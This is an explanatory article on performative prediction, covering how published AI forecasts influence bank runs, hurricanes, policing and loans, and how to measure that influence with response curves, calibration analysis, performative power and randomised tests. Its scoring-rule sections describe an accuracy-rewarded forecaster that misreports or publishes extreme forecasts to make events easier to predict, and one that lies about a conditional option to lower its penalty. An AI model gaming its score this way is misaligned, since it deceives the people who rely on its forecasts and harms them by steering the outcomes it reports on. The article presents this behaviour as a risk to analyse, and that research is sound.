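# Measuring how strongly an AI's published forecasts influence the events they forecast

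## Forecasts that change what they forecast

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described an invented bank, the Last National, which is financially sound on a Wednesday morning in 1932. Men from two factories come to withdraw their savings because they have heard that the bank cannot pay its depositors. Other customers see the queue, become alarmed and join it. A bank lends out much of what people deposit and cannot repay everyone at once, so by Thursday night the withdrawals have ruined the Last National and the rumour has come true. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy: a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true.

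A forecast from a pollster or a piece of software can work the same way. A *performative question* is a forecasting question whose answer depends partly on the published forecast. "Will the Last National fail this week?" is performative, unlike "Will there be an eclipse this week?" The *influence* of a published forecast is the difference it makes to the probability or size of the outcome, compared with another forecast or with none. A *self-fulfilling* forecast moves the outcome towards itself, and a *self-defeating* forecast moves it away, as when a predicted landslide keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote.

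A forecast's influence on the chance of an event can be reported in percentage points or as a percentage change, and readers can confuse the two. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing if no forecast is published and a 3 per cent chance after a gloomy one. The chance has risen by one percentage point, or by 50 per cent of its starting value. A reader who mistakes one measure for the other will misjudge the influence by a factor of fifty.

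Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset, which is sometimes hard to establish. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no good answer to whether the crowd was peaceful before the police charged. Biggs instead asks what would have happened if the police had believed something else and held back. If the crowd would have gone home, the belief made the difference, whatever the crowd was "really" like. Influence depends on the same comparison, so a forecast can have influence even if it was reasonable when the forecaster made it. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake their belief for a mere reflection of the facts. Measuring influence doesn't require this condition, because depositors who understand bank runs can still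 cause one.

### From economics to machine learning

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem twenty years before Merton. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his 1928 argument that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that would alter the outcome being forecast. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid economic forecasts.

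In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, proved that a public forecast can still come true even when people react to it. They assumed only that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, without jumps. Under that condition, at least one forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it is correct once people have reacted to it. Finding such a forecast requires knowing how people respond, and the theorem does not show how strong that response is.

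Machine learning researchers largely ignored this for decades, because the field's standard theory assumed that a model's predictions leave the data unchanged. Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020, founding the field of performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate it with two everyday systems. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

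Morgenstern considered a single authoritative forecast about a whole economy. The newer field mainly studies large numbers of predictions about individuals, whose effects add up. It measures an operator's potential influence by *performative power*, the largest average change in a population's outcomes that the operator could cause by changing its predictions. AI forecasts now take both forms. A chatbot's answer about next year's inflation is close to Morgenstern's case, and a recommender system's predictions about its users are an example of the newer one.

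### What a hurricane forecast can change

Merton thought the self-fulfilling prophecy was unique to human affairs. He pointed out that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Hurricanes complicate this division. A forecast does not change where a storm comes ashore, but it may greatly affect how many people die, because it influences who boards up windows and who leaves town. A forecast's influence therefore depends on which outcome is being considered.

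The best evidence on this concerns money. Molina and Rudik examined every hurricane that made landfall in the United States between 2005 and 2022 in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (2024). They found that forecasts lead people to spend on protection, and that total damage rises significantly when forecasters underestimate a storm. They estimate that better forecasting since 2007 has cut total costs by 19 per cent, or about $2 billion per hurricane. Forecasts probably affect deaths too, since waiting too long to prepare can put lives at risk (FIU News, *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?*), but a dollar figure doesn't show how large that effect is.

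AI contributes directly to these forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center worked with Google DeepMind on a new AI hurricane model and tested it in the 2025 season. That season, the center's forecasters began using AI models as guidance alongside older models that solve the equations of the atmosphere, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. The DeepMind model did better still in 2026, when its average track error up to 6 September was smaller than that of any other publicly available model and of the center's own official forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

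Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, in early October 2026. DeepMind's model had pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning, while conventional models at first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Measuring the AI model's influence on injuries in Destin, for example, would require comparing the number that occurred with the number that would have occurred if forecasters had had only the conventional models. Nobody can observe the second number. The AI model's effect also depended on human forecasters, who weigh its output against other guidance before they tell the public anything.

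Small changes in the wording of an outcome can matter as much as the choice between landfall and deaths. Since 2011, many American cities have used software that predicts where and when crime will be high. Police send extra patrols to those places, and the patrols record crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* explains that the prediction then comes true in the statistics even if the amount of crime has not changed. A forecast of recorded crime is therefore performative in such a city, but a forecast of crimes committed may have no effect on the outcome, or may even be self-defeating if the patrols deter offenders.

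According to the same article, a forecast can have influence only if someone treats it as credible and uses it, and the outcome is sensitive to that use. If any of these conditions is missing, the forecast has no influence, however bold or accurate it is.

### AI forecasts in use in late 2026

Several kinds of AI forecast besides weather models reach people who can act on them. Property websites publish an algorithm's estimate of what a house would sell for, which buyers and sellers can see before they agree on a price. Lenders score applicants on how likely they are to default, and courts and employers use comparable scores. A bad credit score raises the cost of borrowing, which makes default more likely, so legal scholars suspected these scores of being self-fulfilling well before people asked chatbots for forecasts. Recommender systems predict what each user will watch or buy and arrange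 the screen accordingly.

People also ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about the future, and a small industry now sells more specialised forecasting systems. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual product as a general model inside a program that takes it through a long research process. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost him $8 and gave a 7 per cent probability. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8 per cent, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent.

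The customers of these companies can affect the events being forecast. Mantic, another of the startups, supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Its co-founder Toby Shevlane told the paper that AI forecasting was probably already having a small impact on financial markets, because some customers use it when they trade. This was his impression, and he offered no measurement. Still, a forecast can have influence without being public if its buyer acts on it. Published forecasts can reach far more people, though how many of those people can affect the outcome varies from question to question.

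### How accurate AI forecasters are

Accuracy is one reason people act on a forecast. They also defer to the forecaster's reputation, follow what others are doing, or use the only forecast available.

The usual benchmark is ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems give probabilities for events that have not yet happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and compares the AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and others come automatically from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. Scores run from 0 to 100. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 50.

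*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, October 2026) gives the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61. On this scale, Harford notes, a forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to each of a list of events that all happened and a 31.1 per cent chance to each of a list of events that all failed to happen.

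Harford's imaginary forecaster also shows why accuracy differs from *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time, and so on for every other probability. The imaginary forecaster is badly calibrated, because events given 68.9 per cent happened every time. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

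A large caveat to the near-tie on ForecastBench is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and today's AI systems answer different ones. The organisers adjust for difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasts, but both points are fair.

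It also suggests that AI systems may simply copy market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, where 1 would be a perfect match. Copying matters for influence as well as skill, because a forecast that repeats a public price gives readers little new to react to. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 market forecasts on ForecastBench, supports this suggestion for most systems but casts some doubt on it for the leading one. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying the price would have. The two that did significantly better were a system from the company Cassi AI and the median of the superforecasters. Neither result remains significant after correcting for the number of entries tested, so the lead over the market is tentative.

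Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of the 2024 baseline by having people and AI systems compete in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 contest, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human. Together, the two contests make it reasonable to treat the best AI systems as roughly level with the best people. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems.

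Alexander also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?", than on ordinary ones. This weakness matters more here than the league tables do, because allowing for a forecast's own influence means answering a conditional question such as "if the published figure is 60 per cent, how likely is the event?"

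### Telling influence from foresight

A good forecaster's predictions correlate with outcomes whether or not they influence them, often because a *common cause* affects both the forecast and the event. A bank with bad loans attracts gloomy forecasts and is also likely to fail, and it might have failed even if no one had published a forecast. In Alexander's political example, a bad economy in 2026 might lead to a Democratic victory that year and also persist into 2027, so a Democratic win would predict a weak economy without causing it.

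A *randomised experiment* removes the common cause by assigning forecasts at random. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported a famous example in 1968. They gave the children at an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it identified pupils about to make unusual progress. They had actually picked these pupils, about a fifth of the children, at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained significantly more on the same test than their classmates. Because the selection was unrelated to ability, the natural explanation is that the prediction changed how the teachers treated them.

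Biggs warns that such experiments are hard to repeat. After the press reported the result, teachers had reason to be wary of psychologists who gave them lists of gifted pupils. He regards such findings as a lower bound on the effect of belief, because some participants don't fully believe what the experimenter tells them. The same problem applies to experiments that show people an invented AI forecast.

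Researchers cannot hand out false hurricane warnings at random, so for many questions they have to look for a *natural experiment*, an event outside their control that changes the forecast, or who sees it, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A forecasting error can be one. Suppose two equally strong storms hit equally built-up coasts, and forecasters underestimated only one of them. Extra damage from that storm would be evidence of what a better forecast could have prevented, provided the storms were alike in everything else. This may not hold, because storms that strengthen suddenly just before landfall are hard to forecast and might also do more damage, even to a town that had ample warning.

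## What is being measured, and why accuracy cannot show it

Comparing two storms can show the effect of one forecast relative to another. A complete description of a forecast's influence would give the *response curve* q(p), the probability that the event happens if the published forecast is p, for every p the forecaster could have published. If a bank has a 25 per cent chance of a run after a forecast of 30 per cent, then q(0.3) = 0.25.

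*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) uses a function with two inputs, the prediction and the characteristics of the case, because the same prediction can have different effects in different cases. Being refused a loan might bankrupt one firm and barely affect another. In practice nobody knows this function. A forecaster publishes one number and sees whether the event happens, but can't observe what would have happened if the number had been different.

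*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes q(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The last term is zero when p is 10, 60 or 90 per cent, so at those values q(p) = p and the forecast is a fixed point. The newspaper could publish any of the three and be right, although the bank would be much safer with a 10 per cent chance of a run than with a 90 per cent chance.

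### Three measures of influence

The most direct measure is the difference in the event's probability under two published forecasts, q(p₁) − q(p₀). If the newspaper publishes 90 per cent instead of 10 per cent, it raises the chance of a run by 80 percentage points. An experimenter can estimate this difference by assigning forecasts at random.

The *slope* of the curve is how many points the probability moves for each point added to the forecast. At 10 per cent the newspaper's curve has a slope of 0.4, so moving the forecast from 10 to 11 per cent adds about 0.4 points to the chance of a run. At 60 per cent the slope is about 1.2, so readers' reactions amplify a small change in the forecast. If the newspaper publishes 70 per cent, the chance becomes about 72 per cent, and if it corrects its forecast to 72 per cent, the chance rises again. Repeated corrections would take both the forecast and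 the chance to 90 per cent.

Another comparison is between publishing a forecast and staying silent. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe private predictions as hidden in a desk drawer, where they cannot influence anything. Silence is not the same as a forecast of zero, and it may not match any point on the curve, because people who don't see this forecast still have other forecasts and their own guesses.

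These measures can give very different results. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) says that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of graduating is below a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the slope is zero at 30 per cent and at 80 per cent, because a small change in the prediction there doesn't affect who gets help. But a student given 49 per cent may have much better prospects than one given 51, because of the extra attention.

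Suppose few people have wondered whether a small bank is sound. Any published forecast about it, even a reassuring one, may make depositors nervous. If the chance of a run is 5 per cent whatever number is published and 2 per cent if none is, the curve relating the forecast to the chance of a run is flat, but publishing adds three percentage points. A question can therefore be performative even if its curve is flat. Conversely, a forecast that repeats what everyone already believed may change nothing, even though a different number would have changed a great deal.

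The right measure depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release forecasts needs to compare outcomes with and without a published forecast. Someone replacing one AI forecaster with another needs to compare outcomes under their two forecasts. Someone worried about a small bias in one system needs the slope, which is how much the outcome changes per small change in the forecast.

### Three curves with the same calibration record

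The simplest response curve is a straight line, q(p) = a + bp, where a is the probability of the event when the published forecast is zero and b is the slope. The fixed point is the forecast p for which q(p) = p. Solving a + bp = p gives p = a/(1 − b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the fixed point is 0.2/0.5 = 0.40.

The table compares this curve with a flat one and a self-defeating one (a = 0.6, b = −0.5). The self-defeating curve also has its fixed point at 0.40, since 0.6/1.5 = 0.40.

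| Published forecast | Chance of the event, self-fulfilling (b = 0.5) | Chance of the event, no influence (b = 0) | Chance of the event, self-defeating (b = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 100% | 70% | 40% | 10% |

Suppose an AI system publishes a forecast of 40 per cent on 1,000 questions of each of the three kinds. About 400 of the events in each group happen, so the system is equally well calibrated on all three. More questions at 40 per cent wouldn't help tell the groups apart, because the curves differ only at forecasts the system never publishes.

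A varied record doesn't solve the problem. Forecasters often plot how frequently events happened against the probability they gave, and for a calibrated forecaster the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. This is true even if nobody could have influenced any of the events, because the forecaster gave higher probabilities to events that were already more likely. The charts that forecasting platforms publish therefore don't measure the slope of a response curve. Gower-Winter and Krempl make the same point about predictions from an expert or an existing model.

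The size of a forecast's error is also misleading. On a straight response curve, a forecast misses by (1 − b) times its distance from the fixed point. A forecast of 60 per cent, 20 points above the fixed point, misses by 10 points on the self-fulfilling curve, 20 on the flat one and 30 on the self-defeating one. Self-fulfilling influence thus makes a forecaster's mistakes look smaller. Zezulka and Genin consider it the more insidious kind for this reason: doctors will notice that something is wrong if their low-risk patients start dying, but an employment office that denies training to people it has labelled hopeless will see its predictions confirmed.

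A forecaster can reach the fixed point without knowing that it has any influence. Suppose it starts at 80 per cent and replaces each forecast with the frequency it has just observed. On the self-fulfilling curve, its forecasts run 80, 60, 50, 45 and 42.5 per cent. On the self-defeating curve, they run 80, 20, 50, 35 and 42.5 per cent. Both sequences converge on 40 per cent. Machine learning researchers call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that repeated retraining usually finds such a model quickly if the response is smooth enough. The path to 40 per cent would reveal the slope if nothing else changed between rounds, but many other things change in the months between versions of an AI system.

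The term "self-fulfilling" can add to the confusion, because Oesterheld and colleagues apply it to any fixed point, which would include a correct forecast that the sun will rise. A commenter on the related forum post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, objected, and one of the post's authors agreed that the everyday meaning may require at least two fixed points. That meaning would fit the example of the newspaper and the bank, but it would exclude the self-fulfilling curve in the table, which has only one fixed point and a good deal of influence.

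### What a record from before publication adds

A forecaster who has kept private forecasts can compare their calibration with that of the published ones. Suppose an AI system privately gives each event in a group a 30 per cent chance, and 30 per cent of them happen. It then publishes the same forecast for similar events, and because the forecast is partly self-fulfilling, the chance rises to 35 per cent. The system is no longer calibrated. If its makers retrain it until it forecasts 40 per cent, and publishing that figure raises the chance to 40 per cent, it will be calibrated again, and only the earlier records will show its influence.

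van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a version of this for models that guide medical treatment. If a model is calibrated on past patients and is still calibrated after doctors begin to use it, then for each group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. A model that keeps its calibration in this way has been useless for choosing treatments.

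Their theorem covers a simple case in which patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital used to treat all of them or none. Outside such a case, a change in calibration may have other causes, and they warn that before-and-after comparisons also reflect anything else that changed at the same time. The test also compares publishing a forecast with publishing none, so a system could pass it and still have a steep response curve.

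Calibration is only one kind of accuracy. Doctors more often report *discrimination*, which is how well a model ranks people who will have the outcome above people who won't, usually scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that this score can rise because using the model harms patients. In their example, a hospital tries to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy by reserving it for those a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die sooner than they would have with it. The survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours widens, and the model ranks patients better than before.

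In one set of simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 on the discrimination score. Other models lost accuracy because they helped doctors successfully treat the people at highest risk, who then no longer had the worst outcomes. A hospital that judged such a model by its accuracy might withdraw it even though it was working.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

When a response curve has a jump, there may be no fixed point. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the published chance of many infections is above 50 per cent, the government orders social distancing and few people are infected. Otherwise, the government does nothing and many people are infected. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong. The 1954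 proofs that a correct public forecast exists don't apply here, because they assumed a curve without jumps.

Perdomo proved in 2025 that forecasts can be calibrated however the public responds to them, and that a forecaster can learn efficiently from past cases how to make such forecasts. The proof uses algorithms designed for a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Since these algorithms stay calibrated against a deliberate opponent, they also stay calibrated when the public merely reacts. One of them tracks its past errors and searches for a forecast at which the relevant errors balance out. The finished forecaster picks at random among the rules the algorithm used while learning. Its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of past cases.

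The theorem assumes many cases of the same kind and a public that keeps reacting in the same way. Loan applications may come close to this, but presidential elections are rare, and voters may trust an AI forecaster more or less by the next one. "Accurate" here means only that the forecasts match the outcomes on average, both overall and within the groups the forecaster has chosen to check.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can be right on average without making a single correct forecast. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. If a forecaster chooses at random between 50 per cent and a very slightly higher number, every forecast is off by one point, but the errors cancel on average. Events given exactly 50 per cent happen 51 per cent of the time, but no test that treats nearly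 identical forecasts alike can detect the difference.

Perdomo's calibrated forecaster is useless. It forecasts about 50 per cent every time, so its forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. Its average squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, is about 0.25, which is almost as bad as possible on this question. It could instead have made the outcome nearly certain either way. If it always forecast 0 per cent, the event would happen only 1 per cent of the time and the error would be 0.01. If it always forecast 100 per cent, the event would happen 99 per cent of the time and the error would again be 0.01.

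The result also shows that a calibration record cannot show whether forecasts influenced outcomes. Perdomo writes that someone examining these forecasts and outcomes might conclude that the forecaster is "just a great predictor" and has no effect on the data.

### The most that an operator could change

A response curve describes one event. For systems that make predictions about millions of people, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give performative power an exact formula:

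P = sup_{f∈F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u∈U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people who deal with the operator, |U| is the number of them, and u is one of them. z(u) is some current fact about that person, such as how many minutes of video they watch in a day. F is the set of actions open to the operator, and f is one of those actions, such as switching to a different prediction model. z_f(u) is what that fact would be if the operator took action f. The function dist measures how far apart the two values are, which for minutes watched is the size of the difference. E takes the expected value, because people's behaviour is partly random. The sum divided by |U| is the average over everyone. The supremum, sup, is the largest average that any action in F could produce, or the limit the averages approach if there is no largest.

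The formula averages distances, so changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If a new model makes one viewer watch 30 minutes more and another 30 minutes less, total viewing stays the same but the average change is 30 minutes. Similarly, an election forecast could bring out some of a candidate's supporters and keep an equal number at home, changing many people's behaviour without affecting the result. In a very close race, though, a tiny average change could decide the winner.

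Performative power also differs from influence in that it concerns what an operator could do, rather than what a particular forecast did. It is the largest effect the operator could have, so the effect of any one change is a lower bound on it. For example, if the quantity of interest is the event's probability, an experimenter who raises the forecast from 40 to 50 per cent on the self-fulfilling curve in the table will correctly measure a rise of five points. The operator could have raised the probability by 30 points by publishing 100 per cent.

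The bound makes measurement much easier because researchers don't have to find the most powerful action. For instance, an experiment that rearranges a search engine's results gives a lower bound on the search engine's power. That lower bound is the true effect of the change, which a small experiment can still overstate by chance. The operator's power also depends on what F includes. If F includes a forecast of certain failure for every bank in the country, the operator will look very powerful, though this may last only until readers realize what it is doing.

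An operator can improve its predictions by learning more about how people behave or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues use performative power to distinguish the two. They prove that it limits how much accuracy an operator can gain by steering, so an operator with little of it may as well just learn from its data.

### When accuracy pays for a wrong forecast

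Steering becomes a problem when a forecaster's reward depends on accuracy. A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score, a common example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50 per cent and 0.30 for saying 100 per cent.

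This works only if the forecast does not affect the event. On the self-fulfilling curve q(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the expected Brier penalty simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p. Reporting the fixed point of 40 per cent gives an expected penalty of 0.24. The best report is 0 per cent, with an expected penalty of 0.20, even though the event then happens one time in five.

The expected penalty is the sum of q(1 − q), which measures how uncertain the event is, and (q − p)², which measures how wrong the forecast is. With a forecast of 40 per cent, these terms are 0.24 and 0. With a forecast of 0 per cent, they are 0.16 and 0.04. The forecast of 0 per cent is less accurate, but its total penalty is lower because it makes the event easier to predict.

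For the newspaper's bank, the same arithmetic gives the honest forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent an equal expected penalty of 0.09, so the Brier score rates a forecast that leaves the bank fairly safe no better than one that makes a run probable. A forecast of 100 per cent has the lowest expected penalty, 0.054, and publishing it makes the chance of a run 94.6 per cent.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule and under fairly mild assumptions about which response curves are likely, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 100 per cent. They also prove that, for a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, the error in the best-scoring report is at most the steepest slope of the curve, ignoring its sign, multiplied by the report's distance from 50 per cent. The error therefore never exceeds half the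 steepest slope. In the example with a slope of 0.5, the limit at 0 per cent is 25 points and the actual error is 20. If the slope were 0.02, the best-scoring report would be wrong by at most one point.

The self-defeating curve in the table gives a forecaster less incentive to misreport. The best-scoring report is 42.5 per cent, at which the true chance is 38.75 per cent, and it scores only barely better than an honest forecast. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated response functions, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was about 0.10.

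For yes-or-no questions, other scoring rules can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as one likes. They penalize the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which makes them impractical for paying people or training an AI. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report this close for every response curve of a given steepness.

All this assumes a forecaster that knows the response curve and exploits it. An AI system trained only on past events gets no reward for changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that training methods that hold outcome probabilities constant while improving the forecast lead to fixed points, as in the repeated corrections from 80 per cent. The danger is greater for a system whose makers reward it for its score on live, public forecasts.

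### Asking for conditional forecasts

The inventors of scoring rules knew about this restriction. Boeken and colleagues quote a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Boeken and colleagues explore one way around the restriction, asking for a forecast under each possible reaction. In the Covid-19 example, no unconditional forecast is correct, but it is correct to forecast many infections without social distancing and few with it. Publishing both forecasts may change what the government does, but not what would follow from either choice.

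This needs a condition that covers every way the forecast can affect the outcome. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, the condition "without social distancing" isn't enough. Boeken and colleagues admit that the requirement may be hard to justify in practice.

Even when it holds, ordinary scoring rules can reward a false answer. Suppose a client wants some event to happen and has two options, one with a 50 per cent chance of success and one with 25 per cent. An honest forecaster reports both numbers, the client picks the better option, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. A dishonest forecaster reports the 25 per cent correctly but says the better option has only a 20 per cent chance. The client then picks the worse option, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. Nobody tests the false forecast, because the client doesn't take the option it describes. Boeken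 and colleagues go on to prove that, when forecasts can affect the client's choice at all, essentially no ordinary scoring rule reliably rewards correct conditional forecasts.

They offer two remedies. If the client's aims are known, the forecaster's pay can depend mainly on how well things turn out for the client, with a bonus for accuracy small enough that the forecaster never gains by recommending a worse decision. Alternatively, the client can estimate how uncertain the event was and subtract that from the penalty, so that the forecaster gains nothing by making events more predictable. On the straight-line curves, this leaves only (q − p)², which is zero only at the fixed point. The adjusted penalty would reward a forecast of 40 per cent equally on all three curves in the table, so it encourages correct forecasts without revealing how much influence they have. It also requires at least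 two outcomes under each condition that occurs, which a client can collect for loan applicants but not for a single election.

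## Randomising the prediction: tests and sample sizes

Suppose a lender's AI predicts that 500 small firms will go bankrupt within a year and that another 500 will survive. A year later, 30 per cent of the firms predicted to fail have gone bankrupt, compared with 5 per cent of those predicted to survive. The forecasts may have influenced what happened to the firms, the AI may have correctly identified which firms were already at greater risk, or both.

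A better forecaster makes the two harder to separate because, as Gower-Winter and Krempl point out, a predictive model is meant to put different kinds of case into different groups. The lender could limit the comparison to firms with similar debts and sales. But if the AI based its forecasts on exactly those facts, similar firms will have received similar forecasts, leaving little to compare.

Choosing each firm's forecast by coin toss solves the problem, as random selection did in Rosenthal and Jacobson's school experiment. If the forecasts have no influence, about 17.5 per cent of each group will go bankrupt. A difference between the groups that is too large to be plausibly due to chance must come from the forecasts.

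### An A/B test for predictions

Technology companies call this kind of experiment an A/B test. An organisation can use Gower-Winter and Krempl's version before it has built a predictive model. For each new case, a computer picks "yes" or "no" with equal probability and issues this as the prediction. Staff treat it as they would a real prediction and wait for the outcome. They then count how many events and non-events followed "yes" predictions and how many followed "no" predictions, which gives a table of four numbers.

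A chi-squared test measures how far these four counts are from the counts one would expect if both groups had the same event rate. It squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. With N cases in each group, this comes to

χ² = 2Nd² / (2S − S²)

where S is the sum of the two groups' event rates and d is the difference between them. If the predictions have no influence, this statistic exceeds 3.841 only 5 per cent of the time, so researchers usually treat a higher value as evidence of influence. For the lender's original forecasts, which nobody randomised, it would be about 108, even if the forecasts had no influence at all.

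Setting the statistic to 3.841 and solving for N gives the number of cases needed in each group:

N = 3.841(2S − S²) / (2d²)

The same method works for probabilities if the experimenter chooses two forecasts and publishes one at random on each question. On the self-fulfilling curve q(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a forecast of 40 per cent gives the event a 40 per cent chance and a forecast of 60 per cent gives it a 50 per cent chance. S is then 0.9 and d is 0.1, so N is 3.841 × 0.99 / 0.02, or about 190 questions per group. If the two forecasts led to chances of 49 and 50 per cent, N would be about 19,200. An effect a tenth of the size needs about a hundred times as many questions, because the formula divides by d squared.

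An experimenter should plan for more cases than this. The formula assumes that the observed rates will match the true ones, which puts the statistic at the threshold. In practice, chance will push it below the threshold in about half of all experiments, so an experiment of this size would miss a real effect about half the time. Researchers commonly aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The standard formula for this, which *Statistical primer* sets out, roughly doubles the number of cases needed.

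| Event rates after the two forecasts | Cases per group to reach the threshold | Cases per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 21 | 42 |
| 40% and 50% | 190 | 390 |
| 49% and 50% | 19,200 | 39,300 |
| 2% and 3% | 1,870 | 3,830 |

The top row uses the same self-fulfilling curve, but the experimenter publishes forecasts of 20 and 80 per cent instead of 40 and 60. More extreme forecasts greatly reduce the number of cases needed, as long as readers still believe them. The bottom row is the example of a gloomy forecast that raises a bank's chance of failing from 2 to 3 per cent. A difference of one percentage point is easier to detect when the event is rare, because the counts vary less by chance, but the experiment would still need randomised forecasts for more than 7,000 banks.

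### Effects too small to find

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of event rates that a test cannot distinguish with a given number of cases. When event rates are close to 50 per cent, the region covers differences of less than about 4.4 percentage points with 1,000 cases per group, and less than about 1.4 points with 10,000. In their simulations, ten cases per group were enough to distinguish very different rates, but 10,000 were too few when the rates were almost equal.

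A negative result from a small test is therefore weak evidence that a question is not performative. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if influence is too subtle to detect with an affordable and ethical experiment, it may be inappropriate to use a predictive model unless some other method can check for influence. Even a small effect can matter when a model makes many predictions. A model that makes ten million predictions and changes the outcome rate by one percentage point affects 100,000 people.

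A large test can also miss a forecast's influence if the effects work in opposite directions. A forecast of bankruptcy might frighten healthy firms into cutting costs, which saves some of them, and deprive weak firms of credit, which ruins some of those. If the two effects are equally large, the overall bankruptcy rate stays the same. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test cannot rule out influence in such cases. Testing healthy and weak firms separately would reveal the influence, but each group would need enough cases for its own test.

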